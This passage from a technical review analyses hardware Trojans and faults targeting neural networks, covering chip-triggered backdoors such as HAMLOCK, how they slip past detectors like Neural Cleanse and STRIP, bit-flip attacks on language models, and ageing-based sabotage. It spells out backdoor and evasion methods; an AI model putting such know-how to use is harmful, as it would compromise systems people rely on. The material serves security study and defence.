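subject to f_{θ+δθ}(x) = "stop" and f_{θ+δθ}(x + P) = "right of way"

for every picture x in a small collection of stop signs. Here ‖δθ‖₀ is the number of weights that change. The attacker in this scenario has no training data, so Warnecke and colleagues took 30 pictures of stop signs in their own city. They picked a neuron that the pattern could influence strongly, designed the pattern to excite it, and retrained only the network's final layer. A penalty discouraged changes during the retraining, and a last step kept only the largest ones.

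Penalizing the number of changed weights produced very few changes, but they were large, which interferes with quantization. Suppose the weights range from −1 to 1, and 8-bit quantization divides this range into 255 steps of about 0.008. A weight of 0.5 is then about 64 steps above zero. If the backdoor raises a single weight to 4, the steps grow to about 0.02, and the same 0.5 is only about 25 steps above zero. Almost every stored integer in the layer changes, and the Trojan would have to replace them all. Penalizing the total size of the changes instead spread the backdoor over more weights but left the other integers as they were.

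The table gives the number of changed weights needed for a success rate of 90% in the traffic-sign network.

| Share of the picture covered by the pattern | Penalty on the number of changes: before quantization | After quantization | Penalty on the total size of changes: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 139 | 43,739 | 617 |
| 2.25% | 13 | 43,739 | 80 |
| 4% | 3 | 43,739 | 63 |
| 6.25% | 2 | 43,739 | 7 |

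With a larger pattern, the Trojan needs to make far fewer changes, but a driver is more likely to notice the pattern. The number of changes also depends on the network. Three other traffic-sign networks, with more neurons in their last layers, needed between 499 and 654 changes for a pattern covering 2.25% of the picture, compared with 80 here. A face-recognition network needed only five for a pattern covering 7%.

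Warnecke and colleagues then ran the attack on a physical FPGA, using a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. The accelerator has no information about which network it is running, but each instruction to load weights contains their address in external memory. The Trojan compares this address with a stored list and, if it finds a match, substitutes its own values as the weights enter the accelerator.

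With 30 replaced weights and a pattern covering 6.25% of the picture, the attack succeeded 78.15% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%. Quantization alone had already lowered the unaltered network's accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, so an owner would have little reason to suspect a further drop of less than a percentage point. The Trojan increased the accelerator's circuitry by 0.24% and did not slow it down.

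The paper describes this backdoor as reliable, but it failed on more than one in five pictures with the pattern. Replacing more weights raised the success rate, which levelled off at about 83% after 40 changes. The paper also gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that percentage matches the final layer, which has about 44,000 weights, while the whole network has millions. The figure for extra circuitry leaves out the separate programming interface that the Trojan would need in a chip with fixed wiring. Warnecke and colleagues did not build that interface and instead loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA.

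The attacker also needs access to the finished device, first to copy the network and then to program the Trojan. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that this access could come through a routine inspection, a break-in, a remote connection or an infiltrator at the company that supplies the network. They admit that this requires significant capabilities but consider it within reach of states and multinational corporations. The people who alter the chip don't have to be the ones who program the Trojan, and an attacker could put the Trojan in every car but arm it in only a few.

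Anyone with that much access to a car could perhaps just overwrite the weights in its ordinary memory, but the Trojan leaves the stored weights intact, so they pass every integrity check. It would also survive some software updates. When Warnecke and colleagues retrained the network for up to 20 further rounds and then applied the replacements, the success rate remained high. But the Trojan has to find the weights, and Warnecke and colleagues point out that an owner could prevent this by changing the order in which the weights reach the accelerator.

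### Neurons that signal to the chip

*HAMLOCK*, first released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026, describes an attack that does not require later access to the device. The attacker changes the network before deployment so that one to three neurons produce unusually high values when a pattern is present in the input. One small circuit in the chip reads these neurons, and another changes the logits. On a chip without these circuits, the high values have almost no effect on the network's answer.

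The one-neuron version uses a first-layer neuron, which computes a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x + b. The attacker sets the weights outside the pattern's area to zero, so the rest of the picture has no influence. Inside that area, the attacker either gives each weight the same sign as the corresponding pattern value or keeps the existing weights and chooses a pattern to suit them. The attacker then adjusts b so that the neuron's output stays below a threshold for ordinary pictures.

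In an invented example, a colour pattern of 3 × 3 pixels has 27 values, each either −1 or 1. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, with the same sign as the corresponding value, the pattern produces a sum of 2.7. A piece of an ordinary picture that matches the pattern in 20 values and differs in 7 produces 1.3. Adding b = −2 gives 0.7 and −0.7, so the chip can distinguish the two by their sign, which is a single bit.

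The researchers also backdoored a network in the usual way, by adding manipulated pictures to its training data, but found no single neuron that clearly separated pictures with the pattern from pictures without it.

A defender might inspect the first layer for a suspicious neuron, so another version spreads the signal over three neurons in three randomly chosen layers. The attacker takes 100 pictures, with and without the pattern, and searches each layer for a neuron that the network hardly needs but that already reacts to the pattern. The attacker then changes this neuron's weights to strengthen the reaction. The Trojan activates only if all three neurons exceed their thresholds. The circuit checks this by reading only the 8 exponent bits of each 32-bit floating-point value, which give the value's size to within a factor of two.

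The payload raises the exponent of the target class's logit until that logit is the largest. But raising the exponent increases a number's magnitude, so a negative logit would become more negative. A working circuit would also have to handle the sign.

Adding simple logic makes the trigger more selective. In one test, the Trojan required two patterns in different corners of the picture. The attack succeeded in 0% of cases with either pattern alone and in 100% with both. A counter could also keep the Trojan inactive until the device has processed a set number of pictures.

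In a general-purpose accelerator, neurons have no fixed place in the circuit. *HAMLOCK* proposes putting Trojans into a few of the computing units in advance and having the vendor's compiler assign the altered neurons to them, much as Raptis and colleagues did for spiking networks. This solves the problem of not knowing the network in advance, but only for an attacker who controls the chip, the compiler and the weights. *HAMLOCK* argues that a vendor could do this with minimal effort, but its measurements of circuit size come from three accelerators, each designed around one network.

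### Success rates and their limits

The one-neuron attack succeeded on 100% of pictures with the pattern, for every dataset and network. The table shows the results for three neurons and how much each version reduced accuracy on clean pictures. The two figures for one neuron refer to choosing the pattern and to changing the weights.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy lost, one neuron (points) | Clean accuracy lost, three neurons (points) | Success, three neurons |
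|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.0 | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | VGG-16 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 0.8 | 96.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ResNet-18 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.2 | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | VGG-16 | 0.2 / 1.7 | 1.8 | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | ResNet-18 | 0.3 / 1.1 | 1.3 | 96.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | VGG-16 | 2.3 / 2.6 | 2.8 | 93.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | ResNet-18 | 1.9 / 2.6 | 0.8 | 97.0% |

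Without the malicious chip, the network put at most 0.6% of pictures with the pattern in the target class. Clean accuracy was the same with and without the chip in every row, so ordinary pictures seldom if ever activated the Trojan. Any loss of clean accuracy came from the altered weights. An owner who had trained the network might notice a drop of more than two points on ImageNet, but Warnecke and colleagues found that quantization alone lowered accuracy on traffic signs by about three points.

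Success with three neurons depends partly on how many pictures the attacker has. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 70% with five pictures and 98% with 500. Using more neurons also raised the success rate, from 74% with a single neuron in a randomly chosen layer to 97.7% with nine, but clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.3%.

These figures describe a simulated chip. The researchers did not have one made, but they synthesized the Trojan circuits for a 45-nanometre process and estimated that the circuits would add at most 0.10% to an accelerator's area and 3.39% to its power. These estimates don't establish whether a hardware test would find the circuits. The researchers excluded commercial GPUs and CPUs from the threat model because they were concerned with small devices that need custom chips to save energy.

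Such devices often use narrow integers, whereas *HAMLOCK*'s circuits read 32-bit floating-point numbers. A Trojan in an integer accelerator could presumably read the highest bits instead, but quantization weakened Warnecke and colleagues' backdoor and might weaken this one too.

Both teams used a computer to add the pattern to test pictures. A sticker seen from a moving car varies in size, angle and brightness, so a neuron tuned to particular pixel values might not respond to it.

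### Why checks on the model found nothing

Tools for finding backdoors rely on a backdoor having a recognisable effect inside the network. Neural Cleanse, for example, relies on the backdoor creating a shortcut to one class. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that moves other pictures into that class, and an unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. A *HAMLOCK* network classifies pictures with the backdoor's trigger pattern correctly, so there is no shortcut to find. MNTD trains a second model to distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones. This depends on a statistical difference between the two, and *HAMLOCK* leaves very little difference because it changes just a few neurons.

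Neither tool detected any *HAMLOCK* networks, but they also failed to detect DFBA, a recent backdoor used for comparison that exists entirely in the weights. These two tests therefore provide no evidence that moving part of the backdoor into the chip makes it harder to find.

The evidence is much better for two detectors that examine individual inputs and have access to the network's internals. IBD-PSC enlarges some of the network's parameters and checks whether the answer stays the same. TED follows an input through the layers and compares its activations with those of other pictures. Both assume that the network processes a picture with the pattern in an unusual way. This is true of DFBA, and IBD-PSC caught all of DFBA's pictures in every test. Without the malicious chip, however, the network processes *HAMLOCK*'s pictures normally and answers correctly. The highest detection rate for them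 was 26.6%, in a test where IBD-PSC also flagged 27.5% of the clean pictures.

STRIP and BBCal need only a system's inputs and outputs, so the researchers could also test them with the simulated Trojan active. STRIP blends a suspicious picture with other pictures, on the assumption that a backdoor will keep forcing the same answer. With the Trojan active, neither detector did much better than guessing. They scored between 0.37 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

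The complete system does misclassify the pictures, so a harmless network can't explain this failure. Perhaps blending weakens the pattern so much that the neuron no longer reaches its threshold. DFBA also mostly escaped these detectors, with scores between 0.40 and 0.63, so a backdoor doesn't need to be partly in the chip to escape them. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reported that the same input detectors catch an ordinary backdoor almost every time, which is roughly right for IBD-PSC and TED but wrong for STRIP and BBCal.

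This affects how useful the Trojan is to an attacker. In one of *HAMLOCK*'s two scenarios, a customer trains a network and sends it to a dishonest manufacturer, who alters the weights and puts them on the chip. The customer can then test only the finished device, from the outside. The manufacturer could plant an ordinary backdoor such as DFBA and probably pass the same tests, so the Trojan's main benefit would be its more selective triggers. In the other scenario, the customer downloads an altered network from a public repository whose operators have inspected it. Keeping the wrong answers out of the network helps the attacker here, but the attacker has to get the customer to run that network on a chip containing the Trojan.

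Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Fine-tuning continues the training on clean pictures, which is meant to overwrite the connection between the pattern and the wrong answer. A *HAMLOCK* network has no such connection. Even when the defender had pictures with the attacker's own pattern, training had hardly any errors to correct, because the network already classified almost all of them correctly. The researchers think this training may even have reinforced the signal.

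Pruning assumes that neurons which are inactive on clean pictures may serve only a backdoor. This is true of the neuron in the basic one-neuron attack, so the researchers adjusted it to produce non-zero values for clean pictures too, and pruning then left it in place. This change was an adaptation to a particular defence, although the paper's abstract describes *HAMLOCK* as evading defences without adapting to them.

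After fine-tuning or pruning, the one-neuron attack still succeeded in 100% of cases and the three-neuron attack in 89.5% to 100%. The paper's text gives 100% for all settings, but its results table shows the lower values. One pruning method reduced VGG-16's ImageNet accuracy by about 15 points but had no effect on the one-neuron attack.

### Honest chips as triggers

A backdoor can depend on the chip even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor using small differences in how graphics processors round numbers. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. In one calculation whose exact result is 1, an Nvidia A100 gave about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

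Such differences don't normally affect a network's answer. The attacker, who needs access only to the network, first changes the weights so that the two largest logits for one chosen picture are almost equal. The attacker then tries reordering some calculations or flipping a few bits in the weights, and keeps the first version of the network that gives different answers on the two processors. The network might then classify the picture correctly on a company's development machines but wrongly on the machines its customers use.

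With standard 32-bit numbers, this worked in at least about 94% of attempts for every pair of processors whose results differed. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. But each backdoor works only for pictures chosen in advance, and success fell as Möller and colleagues added more pictures. They tested only image classifiers on Nvidia processors.

This backdoor is also far more fragile than *HAMLOCK*. One step of fine-tuning reduced its success rate to 5.98% in one type of network and to below 0.4% in two others. The attack relies on a near-tie between two logits, and almost any change to the weights breaks it. *HAMLOCK*'s neurons are far enough above their thresholds to tolerate small changes.

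### Language models

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown an altered chip giving a large language model a backdoor. Hu-Fu, *HAMLOCK* and the Trojan from Warnecke and colleagues were all tested on image classifiers.

Some other work comes close. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Dharavath and others on Trojans in accelerators for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They report that it found severe losses of accuracy with very little extra circuitry. But a loss of accuracy is not a backdoor, and the article may not concern language models, since transformers can also classify pictures. *CacheTrap* (2025) gives language models hidden behaviour without changing the input or the stored weights, but it injects faults into memory rather than altering the chip.

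Swarup Bhunia, who worked on *HAMLOCK*, told Help Net Security that its method of monitoring activations is "expected to generalize" to language models and that his team is working on such attacks. This is reasonable for the trigger, because a written phrase is converted to the same numbers every time, which makes it easier to recognise than a sticker in a photograph.

The payload is a harder problem. An image classifier gives its whole answer in one set of logits, while a language model produces a new set for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Raising one logit once changes one token, which may be enough if the model only needs to answer yes or no. If the Trojan kept raising the same logit, the model would repeat the same token, which any user would notice. To produce a longer, believable false answer, the attacker would need to store a sequence of tokens in the chip or alter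 the calculations in earlier layers.

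## Chips that lose accuracy without a trigger

An attacker who only wants to make a network unreliable can do so without a trigger or a stored answer, by building a chip that works correctly when the buyer tests it and makes more and more mistakes later. In the earlier notation, T = 1 from the first day, but the payload p depends on the chip's state s, which includes its age, and p is close to zero while the chip is new. Ordinary tests catch most always-on Trojans but miss this one because it hasn't done any damage yet.

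The weakness may be transistors that wear out early, parts too weak for heavy use, or memory that loses its contents. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), a chip with deliberately weakened parts makes errors whenever those parts are under heavy load. An accelerator is a good target because it keeps its multipliers busy most of the time.

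### Early wear and altered silicon

Every transistor wears out eventually, and manufacturers tune production so that chips last at least ten years. *Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans* (Shiyanovskii, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that a dishonest process engineer could slightly shift a production step so that some or all chips on a wafer fail within months or a few years.

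A small shift is enough because lifetimes depend exponentially on the properties of the material. In a metal wire, for example, the current gradually pushes atoms out of place until the wire breaks. The median time to failure is

MTTF = A · j⁻ⁿ · exp(E / kT)

where j is the current density, T is the temperature (not the trigger), k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy an atom needs to start moving. A and n depend on the metal and how the factory made it. At 77 °C, kT is about 0.03 electronvolts. Lowering E from 0.80 to 0.73 electronvolts then cuts the lifetime to about a tenth, for example from ten years to one.

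Production tests check whether a chip works at the time of the test. Manufacturers can also speed up wear in a test, but this takes days, which Shiyanovskii and colleagues consider impractical for production. They conclude that no technique detects every version of their Trojan. Still, a buyer could run this test on a sample for a few days. The sample would have to be fairly large if the attacker had altered only some of the chips. If one chip in twenty were bad, a sample of 20 would contain no bad chips 36% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5% of the time. The 2009 paper supports its proposal with formulas and contains no measurements of altered chips.

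In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) altered only the dopants, the impurities that give each region of silicon its electrical behaviour. A foundry can change these to make a logic gate always output 1 without altering the wires or the outlines of the transistors, which are typically the only features that microscope inspection shows reliably. In one design, the change left a random number generator with only 32 truly random bits, but its output still passed a standard set of statistical tests. In another, it made two gates of an encryption circuit draw more power for certain inputs, which revealed the secret key although the logic still worked correctly.

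Both targets were cryptographic, and the first attack exploited an unusual gap in testing, since for security reasons only a built-in self-test checked the generator. In an accelerator, a gate stuck at 1 is a defect that production tests are designed to detect. Becker and colleagues also mention that dopant changes can alter a circuit's timing. This would be more useful against a neural network because a slightly slow gate can pass a test and fail later.

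*CRESS* (2026), which rates how hard such attacks are, notes that the encryption attack requires changing only one mask. It still rates the attack as highly complex because recovering the key takes special equipment. A saboteur who only wants to cause errors doesn't need to recover a key. Inspectors can make dopants visible with an electron microscope, but Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, expect this to be costly and difficult across a whole chip.

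### Wearing out multipliers by swapping wires

In *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (March 2026), Heidary and Joardar describe a way to make chips wear out faster without changing the production process. They assume that the foundry or an IP supplier alters the circuit and that an honest designer tests the finished chips. The attacker wants the chips to pass the tests but fail later in customers' hands, which would also damage the designer's reputation.

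The alteration swaps wires in a multiplier. A multiplier contains many small adders that each add three bits, and the order of the bits affects the transistors but not the sum. PMOS transistors, a common type, switch on when their input is 0. While one is on, charge slowly collects inside it and raises the voltage it needs to switch, which makes it slower.

Suppose an adder receives the bits 1, 1 and 0, and the second bit controls a particular PMOS transistor. The 1 keeps the transistor off, so it doesn't wear in this way. If someone swaps the second and third wires, the adder gives the same result, but the transistor now receives the 0 and wears. In real use the bits keep changing, so its wear depends on how often its wire carries a 0. Heidary and Joardar chose swaps that concentrate the wear on the multiplier's slowest signal paths.

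At each tick of its clock, a chip stores whatever values have arrived, so a signal delayed by slow transistors leaves a wrong value in storage. Designers leave a safety margin for normal ageing, and the attack uses it up early. In simulations of one 8-bit multiplier, rewiring every adder on the slowest path made it 16% slower than normal ageing would after one year and 29% slower after four, compared with 29% and 48% for another common design.

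Accuracy stayed roughly constant until the margin ran out, then fell. The table shows the accuracy losses after four years. Darknet and VGG11 classify small photographs into ten classes, and BERT classifies sentences as positive or negative.

| Network | Multiplier width | Adders rewired | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 8 bits | slowest path | 40 |
| Darknet | 8 bits | three paths | 53 |
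| Darknet | 8 bits | all | 55 |
| VGG11 | 6 bits | slowest path | 60 |
| VGG11 | 16 bits | slowest path | 30 |
| VGG11 | 16 bits | all | 62 |
| BERT | 8 bits | all | 15 |

Rewiring only the slowest path made about 3% of all possible 8-bit multiplications finish too late after four years, yet Darknet lost 40 points of accuracy. One reason is that a network adds many products to compute each activation. If 3% of the products are wrong, a sum of 100 contains at least one wrong product 95% of the time. Rewiring every adder raised the share of late multiplications to 16%. In the same kind of simulation, a process change like the one Shiyanovskii and colleagues proposed made only 2% of multiplications late.

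Some of the simulation's assumptions favoured the attack. Heidary and Joardar set the safety margin to cover exactly four years of normal ageing, and a manufacturer aiming for ten years would set a larger one. The four years are also presumably years of operation. A chip in a car driven for an hour a day, and powered only during that hour, would need 96 years to reach that total, whereas an accelerator in a data centre may run almost continuously. Nobody has yet published results from a physical chip with these swapped wires.

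A test of the logic can't reveal the swap because the circuit still computes the correct function. If the foundry made the swap, an inspector with a microscope could see that the wires differ from the layout. If an IP supplier made it, the layout also contains the swap, so the chip matches it. An engineer who noticed the swap might not be suspicious, since ordinary design tools also swap equivalent inputs to save time or power.

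### Which bit is wrong

Carries travel through an adder from the low bits to the high bits, so the high bits tend to settle last and are the likeliest to be wrong when a circuit slows down. These are also the bits that matter most. An 8-bit integer in two's-complement format, the usual signed format, has the value

q = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀

where each b is 0 or 1. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form an integer E, and 23 bits that form a fraction m. Apart from a few special cases, its value is

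w = (−1)ˢ · 2^(E−127) · (1 + m)

The table shows how a single bit flip changes one weight in each format. The integer rows continue the earlier example, with a step of 0.01.

| Original weight | Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (8-bit integer) | lowest | 0.04 |
| 0.05 (8-bit integer) | second-highest | 0.69 |
| 0.05 (8-bit integer) | highest | −1.23 |
| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
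| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | sign | −0.5 |
| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

One flip can move the integer by at most 128 steps. In floating point, flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to E and so multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 there, and trained weights rarely fall outside that range, so this flip can make almost any weight enormous.

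An enormous weight does not always ruin the answer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes a 2019 simulation by Hong and colleagues in which almost half of the weights were vulnerable to this flip and accuracy fell by up to 99%. Many of the harmless cases are probably negative weights. ReLU turns an enormous negative sum into zero, so the network loses only one activation.

### How few wrong bits are enough

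Rakin, He and Fan published an influential search for damaging bits in 2019, called Progressive Bit Search. Such searches usually rely on the approximation

ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂w) · Δw

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. A bit is worth flipping if the loss is sensitive to its weight and the flip changes that weight a lot. Progressive Bit Search compares the most promising bits within each layer and then across layers. According to *BitFlipScope* (2025), 13 flips found in this way reduced the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% accuracy to 0.1%.

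*DeepHammer* (2020) carried out this kind of attack with Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. It found that attacking a quantized network requires flipping several chosen bits. Flipping other bits as well made the attack less damaging, so the attacker had to hit only the chosen ones.

*GPUHammer* extended Rowhammer to the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor. The attacker was another user sharing the processor, and the memory's error correction was off. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a single 16-bit weight cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, while flips in a weight's fraction bits lowered it by at most 0.02 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts, each on a different weight. Eight attempts were enough for the average network to lose over 99% of its accuracy.

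That attack found only about 16 flippable bits per gigabyte. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four Nvidia models with error correction off. Error correction repairs one wrong bit in a small block of data and detects two, but it can miss three. With it on, an A6000 under attack crashed about once an hour. The researchers used the flips to crash processors and take control of the computer, but did not test the effect on a network's accuracy.

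Flipping a single bit can ruin the accuracy of a language model with billions of weights. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) found such bits in seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. One flip took Llama 3.1 8B from 68% to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. With 16-bit weights, one flip was enough for every model. When the attacker could alter only 8-bit integer weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 attacks, and the other three took three, five and seven flips. The search allowed only flips that kept a weight within the normal range of its layer, so a check for unusually large weights would have missed them. However, a score far below guessing suggests that the model no longer gave valid answers, which any user would notice.

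Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, show that the accuracy lost to a single-bit flip depends heavily on the model and the search used to find the bit. They took the 64 best bits from each of five searches and flipped them one at a time. In Mistral 7B, 62 of the bits selected by AttentionBreaker, a 2025 search, each cut accuracy by at least half. In Llama 2 7B, only one did, although the other 63 each cut it by between a tenth and a half. In Gemma 2 2B, none cut accuracy by even a tenth, but the older Progressive Bit Search found three bits that each cut it by at least half.

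Wang and colleagues also found bit flips that an accuracy test would easily miss. On Llama 2, at least 14 of the flips found by Progressive Bit Search reduced accuracy by less than a tenth but made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions.

All these attackers act while the chip is in use, or in a simulation of it, and most choose which bits to attack by studying the weights. The experiments therefore measure how sensitive networks are to errors. They don't show that anyone in the supply chain has tampered with a chip, or that a supplier could cause the same errors. A foundry that secretly made unreliable memory could not choose which weights were later stored in the faulty cells.

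*Rotated Robustness* (2026) comes closer to that case because it flipped bits at random. It gave each bit in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, a 0.03% chance of flipping, or roughly 200,000 flips at once for a model of this size. The model became very bad at predicting text in 26 of 500 trials, but performed almost normally in most. In representative failures, the researchers could reproduce the collapse by flipping just one of those bits.

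With sabotaged memory of this kind, about one device in twenty would fail badly, and the others would seem fine. Whether a device failed could also change each time its owner loaded a new network, because different weights would then occupy the weak cells. Training a network to tolerate bit errors might make bad failures less likely.

### Faulty chips that nobody sabotaged

Chips sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error, even when there is no attacker. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases found during large training runs to hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress over the hardware's life. Shiyanovskii and colleagues' Trojan would also fit that description.

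If a faulty chip produces a wrong update during training, the error enters the weights, and every copy of the finished network contains it. The network θ that the owner delivers is then already damaged, so even a perfect chip, with δθ = 0, will run the damaged version.

The 2025 study found that a falling loss, the usual sign of progress in training, can be misleading. The loss on faulty machines stayed similar to the loss on correct hardware, while the weights drifted away from those correct hardware would have produced. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, observed more varied effects in Llama-type models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults produced invalid numbers that spread through the calculation, some caused a short spike in the loss, and some changed the weights permanently. Repeating the latest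 training step after a suspicious update repaired much of the damage.

The location of an error also matters in training, but mainly in the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied faults in both halves of a training step. In the forward pass, faults had lasting effects when they hit the attention calculations, which determine how much each earlier word influences the prediction. In the backward pass, which computes how to correct the weights, location made little difference, and the damage depended mainly on the exponents of the numbers involved.

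These studies show that accidental faults can do the kind of damage a saboteur might want, but not how common such faults are. An owner would need to know how often they occur in the same type of chip, under similar use, to judge whether a run of failures was suspicious.

### Telling sabotage from bad luck

An owner with one failing chip can find out what is wrong with it, but probably not whether the fault is deliberate. Running the same calculation with a slower clock gives late signals time to arrive. If the errors disappear, slow transistors are the likely cause, and if they remain, the memory is more likely to be at fault. Either fault can also occur in an honest manufacturer's chips.

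Comparing many chips is more informative than examining one. A swapped wire is present in every multiplier of every chip made from the same masks, so the same multiplications should tend to fail first on all of them. That pattern is only a reason to investigate, because the slowest path in an untampered design also tends to fail first, and an accidental design error would repeat on every chip. If the chips also fail years earlier than the ageing model predicts, the owner has good reason to open one and compare its wires with the layout. A mismatch would be strong evidence of tampering by the foundry or by someone who altered its files.

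A process change leaves much less evidence. The wires match the layout, and the foundry's records may show only that one production step was slightly off target on certain days, which also happens by accident. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a method that lowers the voltage of an aged chip to magnify the small effects of a hidden circuit, but an attacker who only weakened the material has not added one.

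An attack can also be mistaken for a defect. When an Nvidia processor of the generation tested in *GPUThor* detects an error it can't correct, it retires the affected row of memory at the next reset. After nine such errors in one memory bank, or 512 in total, it reports itself as defective and qualifies for return. A Rowhammer attack by another user could therefore lead the owner to return a processor that nobody in the supply chain had tampered with.

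Replacing a faulty chip with another from the same production run helps show whether the fault was a random defect or the result of altered masks. The replacement will probably work if the defect was random, but if someone altered the masks, it will fail too, though perhaps not for several years.

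## Finding or preventing a Trojan before the chip is used

A buyer who wants to find a Trojan before installing a chip has no failure to investigate and can only compare the chip with a reference. For a functional test, the reference is the correct output for each input. For side-channel analysis, it is usually a golden chip, a chip known to be unaltered. For imaging, it is the layout.

### Random tests and rare triggers

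Functional testing feeds inputs to the chip and checks its outputs. The owner can easily find the correct outputs of a neural network by running the same network on an ordinary computer. If the network uses integers and the software copies the chip's rounding, the chip's logits should match the software's exactly.

Hitting the trigger is much harder. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* describes a demonstration at the University of Florida, in which researchers hid a Trojan in part of an encryption circuit. It waits for one exact sequence of three bytes, or 24 bits. If all sequences are equally likely, each attempt has a chance of p = 2⁻²⁴, about six in a hundred million. The chance of activating the Trojan at least once in N random tests is

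P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

| Trigger length | Chance in a million tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Time at 100 million tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | about 6% | 50 million | half a second |
| 32 bits | about 0.02% | 13 billion | about two minutes |
| 64 bits | about 5 in 10¹⁴ | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | about 17,500 years |

A million tests is not many for hardware. At 100 million tests a second, the rate in Tehranipoor's adder example, a tester would probably hit even the 32-bit trigger within minutes. But that rate assumes a small circuit whose inputs the tester controls directly. If each test is a whole picture and the accelerator processes 1,000 pictures a second, reaching a 95% chance of hitting the trigger takes 14 hours for a 24-bit trigger and almost five months for a 32-bit one.

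Even these figures are too optimistic for a trigger inside a network, because they hold only if every pattern of bits is equally likely at the trigger. The tester controls only the input pixels, and the layers between the input and the trigger limit which activations can occur there. A tester who suspected a particular neuron could use gradients, as attackers do, to search for an image that excites it. Without a particular neuron to target, this search is impractical for triggers that combine several neurons, since a network with 10,000 neurons contains about 167 billion sets of three.

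*HAMLOCK* concludes that logic testing is impractical against its Trojan, which is triggered by unusually high values in one to three neurons. This may be too pessimistic, because the trigger condition is rare only among values that the network itself produces. Factories commonly test chips through scan chains, which bypass the network by letting the tester load values directly into a chip's storage elements. The three-neuron trigger fires when three 8-bit exponents all exceed their thresholds. If each threshold is 130, an activation must be at least 16, and 125 of the 256 possible exponents are high enough. Random bits loaded into all three places would then satisfy the condition (125/256)³, or about 12%, of the time.

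An attacker could respond by narrowing the condition that triggers the Trojan, or by disabling the Trojan whenever the chip is in test mode. Scan chains also don't usually reach values held in large blocks of memory, where many accelerators keep their activations.

The Florida researchers found their own Trojan with a tool called VeriChat, which counted the memory elements in the design file and flagged several that the component didn't need. The tool then simulated the circuit with the exact trigger, and the secret key leaked out over eight clock cycles. Help Net Security points out that the same team designed, planted and found this Trojan, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the tool would work on an unfamiliar one.

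### Comparing a design with itself

VeriChat also ran a formal check, which proved that the circuit could leak data. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover all possible inputs instead of testing a sample, so making a trigger rare does not hide it. Equivalence checking, for example, proves that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same function, but a buyer of third-party IP has no trusted description to compare the design against.

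Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, solve this problem by comparing the design with a second copy of itself. They consider accelerators whose result for one input does not depend on any earlier or later input. Two copies start in states s and s′ and receive the same inputs x. If F_k stands for the signals that the inputs first affect after k clock cycles, the tool tries to prove for every k that

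F_k(s, x) = F_k(s′, x) for all s, s′ and x

The two copies can each start in any state. A hidden counter may be one step from its target in one copy and at zero in the other, so the tool doesn't have to run through the billions of inputs that would normally come before the attack. If the Trojan can make the copies differ, the proof fails and the tool produces an example that points to the affected signals. A second check lists any signals that the inputs never reach, because a Trojan driven only by a timer could be hidden among them.

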